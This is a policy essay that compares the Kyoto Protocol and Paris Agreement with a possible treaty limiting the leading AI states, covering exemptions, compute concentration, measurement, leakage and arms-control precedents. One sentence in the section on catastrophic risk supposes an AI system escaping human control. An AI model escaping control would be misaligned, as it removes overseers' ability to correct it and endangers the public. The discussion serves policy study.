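Developing countries argue that rich states never set the example that was supposed to persuade China and India. Under the bargain of 1992, rich states would act first. Most of those that returned to 1990 emission levels by 2000 did so largely by luck. Dessai and colleagues attribute the success of Britain, Germany and Russia more to unrelated changes in energy use than to climate policy. Then the United States, the largest emitter among the rich states, rejected its limit, and Canada ignored its own and left the Protocol. In Bonn, a group of rich states had promised €450 million a year for climate work in developing countries, but the United States, Japan and Australia had promised nothing.

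This account is hard to dispute for the United States and Canada, but it is less fair to the EU, which accepted limits, met them and took on stricter ones. Nobody had defined what level of cuts or payments by rich states would count as leading, so an exempt state could always say that they had not yet done enough.

The opposing case is that the exemption had turned into a right, which its holders would defend whatever the leading states did. The best evidence is China's reaction to Argentina's target in 1998, more than two years before Bush rejected the treaty. The target would not have required China to cut any emissions, yet China fought to keep the subject out of even informal talks. Developing countries had also refused new commitments in Berlin in 1995 and in Kyoto in 1997. They already wanted to stay exempt when the American exit gave them a much better argument for it.

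American pressure may have made the exempt states more resistant to limits. Kellett and Carpenter report that Indonesia and South Korea had seemed willing to consider commitments until the United States and others made the issue a public cause. After that, a government that volunteered would have looked as if it was giving in to Washington and breaking with its own bloc.

The bound states' generous terms also set a poor example. These states could carry unused allowances into the second commitment period, and Dessai and colleagues predicted that developing countries would demand equally easy targets. China, for example, had little reason to accept a stricter target than Russia, which had surplus allowances.

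No major exempt state followed the bound states' example and accepted a Kyoto limit. The countries that volunteered for limits had other motives, such as an alliance with Washington or the chance to sell allowances. China and India offered voluntary pledges in 2009, but it is hard to give the example much credit for them. By then, several bound states were threatening not to renew their limits, and the large emerging economies were under intense pressure.

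The Protocol's influence on domestic policy is easier to see. South Korea started a national emissions trading system in 2015 and China started one in 2021, after officials in both countries had studied the European system closely. Selling credits to the bound states had also given China experience in measuring emissions. Both governments adopted these policies under their own laws, so they could loosen them without other countries' permission.

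## What did the Paris Agreement change, and what did it give up?

Under the Paris Agreement, adopted in December 2015, every state sets its own climate target but has no treaty duty to reach it. This ended the division between bound and exempt states and brought in almost every country, including China, India and the United States, though the United States had left for the second time by October 2026. The agreement gave up the core of Kyoto, a numerical limit that a state had to meet. It aims to keep warming well below 2°C, but in October 2026 the UN expected about 2.6°C by 2100 even if governments keep all their promises.

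### From Bali to Durban

The exemption gradually disappeared over eight years, mostly through changes of wording. In Bali in December 2007, governments opened a second track of negotiations under the 1992 convention, alongside the one on new Kyoto limits, to bring the United States back into the talks. Rajamani shows how far the Bali decision departed from Kyoto. The decision allowed the United States and India to make the same kind of promise. Developed countries could offer "commitments or actions", with or without a numerical limit, and developing countries would take "nationally appropriate mitigation actions", which each would choose for itself, with money and technology from abroad.

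Over the next two years several governments proposed what Kyoto lacked, a rule for moving states into Annex I as they developed. Australia wanted the test to be objective. It pointed out that six of the fifteen largest emitters, including China, Brazil and South Korea, were exempt even though they had higher incomes per head than Ukraine, which was in Annex I. Japan and Turkey also suggested sorting countries by income per head, and the United States suggested using emissions and economic development.

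The Group of 77 answered with a "firm rejection" of any attempt to divide the exempt states. Its members expected to lose bargaining power if they split, and they argued that the exemption rested on historical responsibility. Rich countries had therefore asked for something close to a leader-first limit by 2008, but the states it would later have covered refused it.

The new agreement was due in Copenhagen in December 2009, and 125 heads of state and government attended. A small group of them negotiated the Copenhagen Accord behind closed doors. Sudan, Tuvalu and a bloc of left-wing Latin American governments rejected it, so the conference could only take note of the accord, which had no legal force. Each state chose its own pledge and entered it in one of two lists: targets for Annex I states and actions for the others. China promised to cut its emissions per unit of output by 40 to 45 percent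 between 2005 and 2020, and India promised 20 to 25 percent.

States that produced 87 percent of the world's emissions eventually made pledges under the Copenhagen Accord, while Kyoto's second round of limits covered less than a sixth of emissions. But the pledges fell well short of what a 2°C limit required. In Cancún, a year after Copenhagen, the parties turned the accord into a formal decision and described the pledges of Annex I and non-Annex I states in nearly identical language.

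At Durban in December 2011, the European Union said it would accept a second round of Kyoto limits only if all states agreed to negotiate a treaty that covered everyone. Brazil, China and India replied that renewing Kyoto was a legal obligation, not a bargaining tool. Most developing countries gave way because they might otherwise have lost Kyoto altogether, and the small island states sided with the EU. India held out for the vague term "legal outcome", which was in the draft decision that the UNFCCC (2011) circulated on December 10. It finally accepted "agreed outcome with legal force" in a 3 a.m. huddle on the conference floor.

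The Durban decision said the new instrument would be "applicable to all Parties" and did not mention common but differentiated responsibilities. Developed countries would accept that phrase only if the text said the principle must reflect "contemporary economic realities", which India regarded as an amendment to the convention. According to TWN's *Durban Update No. 25* (2011), a bulletin from a network of developing-country campaigners, diplomats said the United States was especially adamant about leaving the principle out. As a compromise, governments placed the instrument "under the Convention", which includes the principle. C2ES (2011), an American policy institute, concluded that governments had effectively discarded Kyoto's stark division between developed and developing countries. That conclusion was somewhat premature, since the dispute continued until the last day in Paris.

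### The US-China announcement

In Warsaw in 2013 the parties invited every state to prepare an "intended nationally determined contribution", so from then on each state would decide for itself what to offer. The term uses "contribution" because China and India had objected to "commitment". A co-chair of the talks, whose recollections IIED (2021) published, believes the idea would have failed if the chairs had not put forward their own text.

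It was still unclear whether the two largest emitters would offer much. On November 12, 2014, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions to 26 to 28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, or earlier if possible, and planned to get about 20 percent of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. Neither promise was binding, and China's allowed its emissions to grow for about sixteen more years. But the announcement weakened two excuses for inaction. Bush and the Canadian government had pointed to China when they rejected Kyoto, and China could point to the United States.

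The two presidents also agreed that the new agreement should reflect the contentious principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, with the added words "in light of different national circumstances". IISD describes the announcement as a major breakthrough. The added words imply that a state's responsibilities change as its economy does, which the 1992 list did not allow for.

By the end of October 2015, a month before the Paris conference, 147 parties with 86 percent of global emissions had submitted their climate pledges. Governments did not negotiate the numbers in those pledges at Paris, whereas at Kyoto they were still settling their numbers on the final night.

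### What a state has to do

Rajamani, in *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement*, distinguishes obligations of result from obligations of conduct. An obligation of result, like Kyoto's, requires a state to reach its target, while an obligation of conduct requires only that it take certain steps toward the target. Rajamani, who was on the climate secretariat's drafting team in Paris, finds that the agreement's duties on emissions are all obligations of conduct. The EU and the small island states had wanted states to have a duty to implement or achieve their national contributions. The United States, China and India, none of which had ever had a Kyoto limit in force, were among the opponents of that duty.

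The table sets out the main provisions of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*.

| Step | Key word in the text | Legal duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a contribution every five years | "shall" | Yes |
| Pursue domestic measures aimed at meeting it | "shall" | Yes |
| Meet it | "intends to achieve" | No |
| Make each contribution stronger than the last | "will" | No, but a firm expectation |
| Report emissions and progress | "shall" | Yes |

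Suppose a state that emits 100 Mt a year promises to emit no more than 70 Mt in 2035. It passes a carbon tax and reports its emissions on time, but emits 85 Mt that year. It has still complied with the Paris Agreement. Under Kyoto, it would have had to cover the extra 15 Mt with credits or accept a penalty.

The only pressure on states comes from publicity. Experts review each state's reports, and the other parties can discuss its progress. Every five years, starting in 2023, the parties hold a "global stocktake", in which they may assess only their collective progress, not any one state's target. A committee promotes compliance in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" manner. Each state also decides for itself whether its new contribution is stronger than the old one, so it could claim progress by changing the type of target, for example from one covering a single industry to one covering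 the whole economy.

### Where differentiation survives

The Paris Agreement does not mention Annex I. It refers to developed and developing countries but does not define the terms or list the members of either group. Article 2(2) contains the formula from the US-China announcement. Article 4(4) says developed countries "should continue taking the lead" with absolute emission targets for their whole economies. It also encourages developing countries to move toward such targets "over time", and Article 4(1) recognizes that their emissions will take longer to peak.

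The Paris Agreement resembles a leader-first arrangement without an automatic trigger. The direction in which developing countries should move is clear, but no date or income level obliges them to do so.

The sharpest remaining division is over money. Under Article 9, developed countries "shall" provide financial support to developing ones, while other countries are only encouraged to contribute. The article doesn't specify an amount. Rich countries had promised in Copenhagen to mobilize $100 billion a year by 2020, but reached that figure two years late.

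The Paris Agreement largely ended the old division between developed and developing countries in reporting. China, India and their allies argued for separate systems until the end of the conference, but the EU and other rich states prevailed. All states now report under one system, with flexibility for developing countries "that need it in the light of their capacities". To get easier terms, a state therefore has to claim that it lacks capacity, whereas under Kyoto it only had to be absent from the Annex I list.

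### "Shall" and "should"

On the last afternoon in Paris, American officials noticed that Article 4(4) of the final text said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets. They had expected "should", which the next sentence used for developing countries. Secretary of State John Kerry told the French presidency that the United States could not join with that wording. The organizers treated the word as a clerical error. An official read out the correction along with several minor ones, and the conference adopted the agreement minutes later.

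The word "shall" would have given the United States a legal duty to have an absolute emissions target. In 1992 the first Bush administration had assured senators that it would bring them any later agreement with binding targets and timetables for approval. Without that duty, the remaining obligations were mostly procedural, such as submitting plans and reports, and they built on the convention that the Senate had approved in 1992. Obama's lawyers concluded that he could join the agreement on his own authority, and he did so in September 2016, on the same day as China.

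Paris also helps explain why Kyoto failed in Washington. China now had duties of the same form as the American ones, over the same years, which partly met the first Byrd-Hagel condition. Yet Obama had no prospect of winning 67 votes in a Senate with a Republican majority. This supports the view that China's exemption was only one of the obstacles to Kyoto, although the comparison is imperfect because a senator could still object that China's emissions were free to grow until 2030.

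### How different are the two treaties?

The main argument for the Paris Agreement is that nearly every country joined it. It entered into force less than eleven months after adoption, while Kyoto took more than seven years. When the United States left in January 2026, the only other parties to the UN climate convention that were not in the agreement were Iran, Libya and Yemen. Rajamani calls the agreement the most ambitious outcome possible in a deeply divided political context.

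Critics of the Paris Agreement argue that a state can choose an easy target, call it ambitious and then miss it without consequences. IISD reports the argument that the agreement gave up some effectiveness to include all states, because they would not have accepted strict legal obligations.

Depledge objects that writers exaggerate the contrast between Kyoto and Paris. If governments largely settled their own Kyoto targets and could refuse new ones, Paris gave up less than its critics suppose.

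But Kyoto's legal duty did affect states that were willing to stay. The nine states that exceeded their first limits used credits to cover the excess, which the Paris Agreement would not have required. Bargaining also strengthened some Kyoto targets, including the American one. States did not bargain this way in Paris because each had already announced its contribution.

Paris also gave up comparable targets. Kyoto's targets all took the same form, but the first Paris contributions ranged from absolute cuts to targets for emissions per unit of output, and some depended on foreign aid. India's included a goal to promote a healthy and sustainable way of living, which no expert reviewer could measure.

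### The court's opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice restored some of the legal force that the negotiators had left out. The UN General Assembly, on the initiative of the Pacific island state of Vanuatu, had asked the court what duties states have to protect the climate. The court unanimously held that a state's freedom to set its own contribution is limited. The state must use due diligence, which means doing what it reasonably can, and the contribution it submits every five years must be capable of adequately helping to meet the 1.5°C goal.

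The court also found that customary international law requires states to prevent significant harm to the climate. This law binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, so the duty still applies to a state that has left the Paris Agreement. A state that fails to regulate emissions or that subsidizes fossil fuels may be acting unlawfully, and it may owe compensation if someone can prove that its conduct caused the damage.

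The court said that a state's status as developed or developing can change with its circumstances. Australia and Japan had argued something close to this in 2008, though the court set no threshold. The opinion is advisory, and the United States does not accept the court's general jurisdiction, so the opinion's main effect will probably be in national courts and later negotiations.

### Results after eleven years

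Submitting new contributions is one of the few steps that the Paris Agreement makes compulsory, but countries that fail to do so face no penalty. The new contributions were due in February 2025, and little more than a dozen states met the deadline. About two-thirds of countries have now submitted them, according to the UN summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

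The contributions are weak. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) gives the main figures from the UN report published in October. The world emitted 58.4 Gt of greenhouse gases in 2025. If states carry out their pledges in full, emissions will fall by 11 to 15 percent by 2035. They would have to fall by 45 percent to limit peak warming to 1.7 or 1.8°C and return it to 1.5°C by the end of the century. The report concludes that the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C.

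The pledges also add little to what governments are already doing. ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) reports that the UN expects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under present policies and 2.6°C if states keep their pledges. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from an independent group of analysts, estimates 2.7°C and 2.6°C for the same two cases and finds that climate action has essentially stalled for five years. Its estimate falls to 1.9°C if governments also meet all their long-term pledges, such as reaching net-zero emissions by mid-century. But few of the leaders who made those long-term pledges will still be in office when they fall due.

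Climate scientist Rogelj (2026) notes that states on track to meet their pledges have typically set them well above where their emissions were already heading. Russia's Kyoto target was also well above its expected emissions. Who chose the target seems to matter more here than whether it was binding.

China's new target shows both what the Paris Agreement gained and what it gave up. In September 2025 Xi announced that China would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to 7 to 10 percent below their peak by 2035. This was China's first promise to reduce its total emissions, and Kyoto had never produced one. Article 4(4) of the Paris Agreement encourages developing countries to set such targets. But Xi did not state the level or the year of the peak, and a higher peak would make the target easier to meet. The cut is also much smaller than the 45 percent that the UN report calls for worldwide.

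Growth in global emissions has slowed from an average of 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 percent a year since 2016. In 2019 the UN still expected more than 3°C of warming even if states met their pledges. The agreement's contribution is hard to measure because solar and wind power spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and a pandemic interrupted the period. Nearly every state joined Paris, so researchers can't compare members with a similar group of non-members, as they could for Kyoto.

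### Did universal coverage protect the agreement from US withdrawal?

The Paris Agreement did not keep the United States in. President Donald Trump announced the first withdrawal on June 1, 2017, but it took effect only on November 4, 2020, because the agreement barred states from giving notice in the first three years and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. Joe Biden rejoined on his first day in office in January 2021. Trump began the second withdrawal on his own first day back, in January 2025, and it took effect on January 27, 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026).

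The reasons Trump gave in 2017 for leaving the agreement were much the same as those in the Byrd-Hagel resolution twenty years earlier. He complained that China could increase its emissions for 13 more years and cited an estimate of 2.7 million lost American jobs. China had given up its exemption, but the terms were still unequal, so the old objection still applied. It can always be raised against an agreement that asks less of poorer countries. Joining without a Senate vote also made it easier for the United States to leave, since each president could undo the last one's decision.

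The United States is also leaving the 1992 convention, and that exit is due to take effect in 2027. This could keep it out of the Paris Agreement for longer, because only parties to the convention can join the agreement. A later president would have to rejoin the convention first, and lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 consent would still be enough.

Paris has held together much better than Kyoto did after an American exit. No other party had left by the time the second US withdrawal took effect. In *2025*, an article in the environmental magazine Grist, Sadasivam (2025) describes the rest of the world, led by China, as racing to build renewable energy while the United States isolated itself. Paris had already entered into force when Trump announced his first withdrawal, so the remaining states could not demand concessions by threatening to block it, as Russia and Japan could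 with Kyoto in 2001. China also had a target under Paris, so Japanese and Canadian ministers could not complain that it was exempt.

The withdrawal still did damage. The UN report attributes its worse outlook partly to the American exit, and its lead author estimates that the change in US policy will add about 0.1°C to warming by 2100. American emissions rose by 133 Mt in 2025, 70 percent of the combined increase across all countries whose emissions grew.

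Universal coverage is probably only part of the reason the Paris Agreement has survived. Governments also have little reason to leave, since one that wants to do less can submit a weak target or miss a strong one without facing a bill like the one Canada avoided by leaving Kyoto. Anyone copying the Paris model for AI would have to decide whether to copy its universal coverage or its lenient targets, because universal coverage has never been tested under Paris with limits that states must meet.

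## How far does the comparison with AI hold?

An AI version of Annex I would almost certainly include China, the country whose exemption the US Senate attacked in 1997. The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power and train nearly all of its most capable models. Binding both would avoid the best-known objection to Kyoto. But the two main states it bound would be military rivals, and AI changes far faster than emissions did.

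### Who would be on the list?

Frontier AI depends on computing power, and most of it is in the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, gives October 2026 estimates that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving about 18 percent for everyone else. The American share is still growing and reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* from the Taiwanese site Yam News (2026). Epoch AI also found that Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in supercomputing, had only marginal roles in AI computing by May 2025.

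Training, the process of building a model from data, is even more concentrated. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's database of notable models, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models.

China is much closer to the United States in model quality than in computing power. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. On December 3, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had reached a level that a closed American model reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

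The lag is longer for hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at four to seven. All these comparisons use public models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

The choice of criterion would decide who is on the list.

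| Criterion | States it would bind | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of the world's AI computing power | United States | China would be exempt, with models only months behind |
| At least 10 percent of it | United States, perhaps China | China's estimated share is almost exactly 10 percent |
| A model within six months of the best | United States and China | Outsiders cannot date a laboratory's private models |
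| Production of the leading AI chips | Taiwan | Taiwan is not a UN member and trains few frontier models |

Before Kyoto, governments tended to propose formulas that favored themselves, and they would probably do so again in AI negotiations. China would have reason to prefer a test based on computing power, while the United States would want one based on the quality of models. The method of counting computing power also matters. Yam News reports that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average.

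Governments could also list the members of existing alliances instead of setting a criterion, as they did in 1992. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes for the sake of argument that China and the members of NATO sign a treaty. That list would bind Albania but leave out Japan and South Korea.

A limit on only the United States and China would cover a far larger share of AI computing power than Kyoto's limits covered of emissions. In 1997 the exempt states produced about 40 percent of emissions, and one of them, China, would soon become the largest emitter. Today all states other than the United States and China have less than a fifth of AI computing power, so binding only the leaders would be easier in AI than in climate. Such a limit would also meet the first Byrd-Hagel condition, since China would be bound over the same period as the United States, but not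 the second, which concerns harm to the American economy.

China might resist being classed as a leader. Its claim to be a developing country is still contentious in Washington. In 2023 the House of Representatives unanimously passed a bill called the "PRC Is Not a Developing Country Act". *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025), one of the few direct comparisons of Kyoto with AI, traces the push to deny China that status partly to its exemption under Kyoto.

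### Capability instead of past harm

Rich states had to go first on climate partly because of their past emissions. The leading AI states have no comparable record of past harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, such as car crashes and biased hiring decisions, but the most serious dangers it describes have not yet happened. A treaty would single out the leading states mainly because they can build dangerous systems now.

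A permanent exemption is harder to defend for AI than for emissions. India can fairly argue that it has contributed much less to global warming per person than Britain has. If India trained a frontier model, it could not make a similar argument about AI, because its model would create the same kind of risk as an American or Chinese one. Capability is therefore a better reason to bind the leading states first than to bind only them.

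Historical responsibility is a weaker reason for the leading states to accept limits that others avoid in AI than it was in climate policy. A senator who thought the United States owed something for a century of burning coal might think it owes nothing for AI. Other countries could reply that American companies trained their models on the whole world's writing without paying for it. That is an argument for sharing the profits, but it does not explain why safety limits should start with the United States.

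An exemption from AI limits would also be worth less to most states than an exemption from Kyoto's limits was. Every country burned fuel in 1997, so every exempt state gained some freedom to emit. A country without a frontier developer gains almost nothing today from permission to train a frontier model.

### Can one system do the damage?

A climate treaty that covers only some countries can still give a partial benefit, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. If a treaty covers half of the world's emissions and cuts them by a tenth, global emissions fall by 5 percent, before any leakage to countries outside the treaty.

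Some AI risks also build up gradually. Grey and Segerie list mass unemployment, the spread of false information and growing dependence on machines among them. But a single system could also cause a disaster, for example by helping someone design a pathogen or by escaping human control. The worst such disasters would be irreversible, so governments could not learn from them and then tighten the treaty.

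Partial coverage can still help when a single AI system could cause a catastrophe. If ten developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing one in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18 percent. A treaty that stopped nine of them would reduce it to 2 percent, roughly the same proportional reduction as stopping nine of ten equal polluters would make in emissions.

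The result is different if the danger begins at a level of capability that every developer will eventually reach. Stopping nine of ten developers then only delays the danger until the tenth reaches that level. If American laboratories stopped at today's level and Chinese ones continued at their present pace, the delay would be about three months by Raschka's measure. It could be longer if American private models are further ahead. If China were bound too, the delay would depend on how quickly a third state could catch up, which is much harder to estimate.

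This makes a leader-only limit riskier for AI than for climate, especially if it lasts a long time. But the limit is easier to justify at home in one respect. Most of the benefit of a country's emission cuts goes to other countries, while a country that stops its own laboratories from building a dangerous system protects its own people even if no other country joins. That argument will persuade a government only if it thinks its own laboratories are a serious source of the danger.

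### Limits between rivals

Most of the large states bound by Kyoto were allies or trading partners, and their disputes were about money. Perlo points out that the argument over China's status in the climate talks never involved the national security concerns that surround AI.

Those concerns are strong on both sides. China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for defense and attack, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have little time to pull ahead. Even Anthropic, whose chief executive called for a slowdown in September, has urged American policymakers to secure a large lead over China by 2028, though it also supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety.

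A limit on only one of the two rivals would therefore have almost no chance. Binding both is more promising, because the United States and China would each place a high value on a reliable limit on the other's AI. Under Kyoto, by contrast, Japan gained little when Canada accepted a target.

Each of the two leading AI states would also fear cheating much more than Kyoto's members did. Secretly exceeding an emissions limit saves a state some money, while secretly training a stronger model might give it a military advantage. States have accepted intrusive inspections when frightened enough. Finke attributes the inspections under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a strong belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Unless both governments come to believe something similar about AI, their rivalry makes an AI limit harder to agree on than a climate limit.

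### What would the limit count?

Under Kyoto, a tonne of carbon dioxide meant the same thing in 2012 as in 1997. Many proposals for AI would limit training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model, but how capable a model a given amount of compute can produce changes over time. Finke warns that a cap on training compute, even one set below today's usual levels, would not stop progress because algorithms and training data would keep improving.

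Suppose developers could get the same result each year with a third of the computation they needed the year before. After three years, a fixed cap on computation would allow a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start. To hold capability steady, the cap would have to fall by two-thirds every year, whereas Kyoto required a state's written consent for any change to its limit.

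Size is an unreliable measure of a model's capability, because better data alone can make a large difference. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, but does about as well on several benchmarks. The report attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of data. However, having fewer parameters does not mean that training used 90 times less computation, and several benchmarks do not cover everything a model can do.

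National totals, which Kyoto used, would be an even worse measure. Frontier laboratories probably use less than half of all AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, so a state could reduce its total while its best laboratory grew. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that what matters is how much computing power a single project can concentrate. It estimated that even Google had only about 15 percent of the world's advanced computing power, while China's DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. If China pooled its chips better than the United States did, it could catch up with a much smaller national total. An AI treaty would therefore need to limit individual training runs or developers.

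Reporting on AI also risks revealing more than reporting did under Kyoto, since a government gives away few secrets when it publishes its emissions. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. Inspectors from a rival country would have more trouble getting access to such evidence.

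On measurement, then, a limit on AI is clearly harder than one on emissions. The easiest thing to count is the chips.

### Moving AI development abroad

Leakage under Kyoto probably offset less than half of the emissions cuts in the bound states, and it came partly from production moving to exempt states. A finished AI model can move to an exempt state in the time it takes to download a file. Once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, nobody can recall them. The UK's AI Security Institute calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder reports.

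A limit on new training would not reduce that risk. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Open weights also help exempt states catch up, because a country without a frontier developer can start from a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of training one from scratch.

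New data centers take only a little longer. The fastest frontier facility so far took about four months to build, according to Finke, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one, which uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, allows 12 months. Developers may not need to build anything, since Epoch AI notes that American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power outside China, with some restrictions. Kyoto counted emissions in the country where they occurred. If an AI treaty counted training the same way, an American company could comply by training its next model in an exempt state. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to the company wherever it operates.

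Still, data centers need chips, which are much harder to replace than steel or cement. Stanford HAI finds that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, which makes China's main alternative, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. The main bottleneck is advanced memory, and Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. The United States, with Taiwan's help, could therefore deny chips to exempt states that hosted projects evading the limits, although this would strengthen the charge of entrenchment.

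Smuggling weakens that control. Epoch AI estimates that chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s reached China illegally through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Such mismatches can help investigators find smugglers, but an estimate whose upper bound is more than five times its lower bound would be a poor basis for ruling on compliance.

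Leakage could also happen in reverse. AI developers that are behind can learn from the leaders, including by distillation (training a model on the output of a better one). Anthropic wants the American government to disrupt Chinese distillation efforts. If the exempt developers depend heavily on distillation, a limit on the leaders would slow them down too.

Finished models can spread to countries not bound by the limits far more easily than factories can move there. The ability to train new frontier models probably spreads less easily, as long as so few companies can make the chips required.

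### Seven years against four months

Kyoto took 86 months to get from adoption to entry into force. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), tracks AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model can complete half the time. On METR's mostly software-related tasks, the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold in a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. Another year at that pace would take them to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

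Kyoto took 86 months to enter into force, which would allow 24 doublings, too many for a sensible forecast. Even the Paris Agreement, which entered into force in less than 11 months, took long enough for three doublings, an eightfold increase. Physical capacity is growing fast too. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

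Estimates of who is ahead can also go out of date quickly. In May 2026 Dario Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a competitive new model, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described Chinese models as advancing at "astonishing speed". Epoch later estimated the gap on cyber at six to seven months, still within Amodei's range but at the lower end. By comparison, China's emissions overtook America's nine years after Kyoto was adopted.

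A list like Annex I, which was almost 13 years old when Kyoto took effect, would be useless at this pace. The notice period for withdrawal would also need to be shorter. Kyoto required a year, but Finke recommends four months for AI, so that the bound states could respond before an outsider finished a data center large enough to rival theirs. A short notice period would reassure governments that they could react in time, but it would also make the treaty easier to abandon.

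The speed of AI development makes a limit much harder to negotiate, but it could make promises easier to enforce politically. The leaders who sign an agreement could still be in power when its limits start and when a third state reaches the threshold for joining. Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol, but its limits were due to begin seven years after he left office.

### Is arms control a better precedent?

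Kyoto tried to limit greenhouse gas emissions from whole economies over many years. An AI treaty would restrain a few companies, most of them in two rival powers, and cheating by one state might endanger another's security, which seems much closer to arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to treaties limiting their nuclear weapons despite deep distrust, so those treaties should be a better guide than Kyoto to inspections, secrecy and withdrawal.

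Finke sees features of both arms control and environmental agreements. Like nuclear and biological weapons, AI carries a risk of human extinction, but limits on AI, like environmental rules, could mean giving up economic benefits. Companies can use the chips that train a frontier model to serve paying customers, whereas a missile has no commercial use. Companies and legislators would therefore raise many of the objections they raised against Kyoto.

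Arms control is a better precedent than Kyoto for verification, since Kyoto offers little help with inspecting a rival's data centers. There is also no reason to expect Kyoto's leakage rate to apply to AI. But arms control treaties have had the same trouble as Kyoto with states they do not bind. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defenses only in the United States and the Soviet Union. George W. Bush, who had rejected Kyoto in 2001, withdrew the United States from the missile defense treaty in 2002 because he wanted defenses against countries outside it, such as North Korea. When the United States left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, its main complaint was Russian cheating, but American officials also objected that China was free to build such missiles.

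Kyoto is most useful as evidence of what happens when bound states comply but their competitors are not bound. Every state that stayed bound met its first limit, yet several refused a second. A treaty between the United States and China could face the same problem, even with excellent inspections, once a third state began to train frontier models. Competition from unbound states would start out smaller than it was in 1997, since no other state now trains models on a comparable scale, but it could grow much faster.

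## Who would object to limiting the leading AI states first, and why?

American politicians would object to any limit that did not bind China, and many would object even to one that did. China would probably object less to the duties of a leading state than to being classified as one. States further behind might welcome limits on the leaders, but they have reason to resist a rule that would later extend those limits to them. American senators would probably insist on such a rule. Companies would warn that AI development will move abroad, much as heavy industry warned in 1997 that factories would.

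Hardly any government has taken a public position on limiting the leading AI states first. Evidence of who would object, and why, comes mainly from what officials have said about pauses, export controls and the right to develop AI, and from how similar objections fared under Kyoto.

### The Byrd-Hagel tests applied to AI

In 1997 the Senate wanted any climate treaty to bind developing countries over the same period as the United States and to do no serious harm to the American economy. Neither test applies to AI treaties, but they are a good guide to what American politicians ask of any limit. The answers in the table are inferences because the economic harm depends on how strict the limit is.

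| States under the limit | Does it bind competitors over the same period? | Does it avoid serious economic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | No | Very doubtful, because business could also go to China |
| United States and China | Yes, for now | Doubtful, though China would no longer gain from American restraint |
| Every state above a capability threshold | Yes, including later competitors | Doubtful, but companies would have the least to gain by moving |

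A limit on the United States alone has powerful opponents. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Mitch McConnell made much the same argument about factories in 1997. Democrats share the concern. At a congressional hearing in June, both parties supported keeping the American lead (Quaggin, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, 2026).

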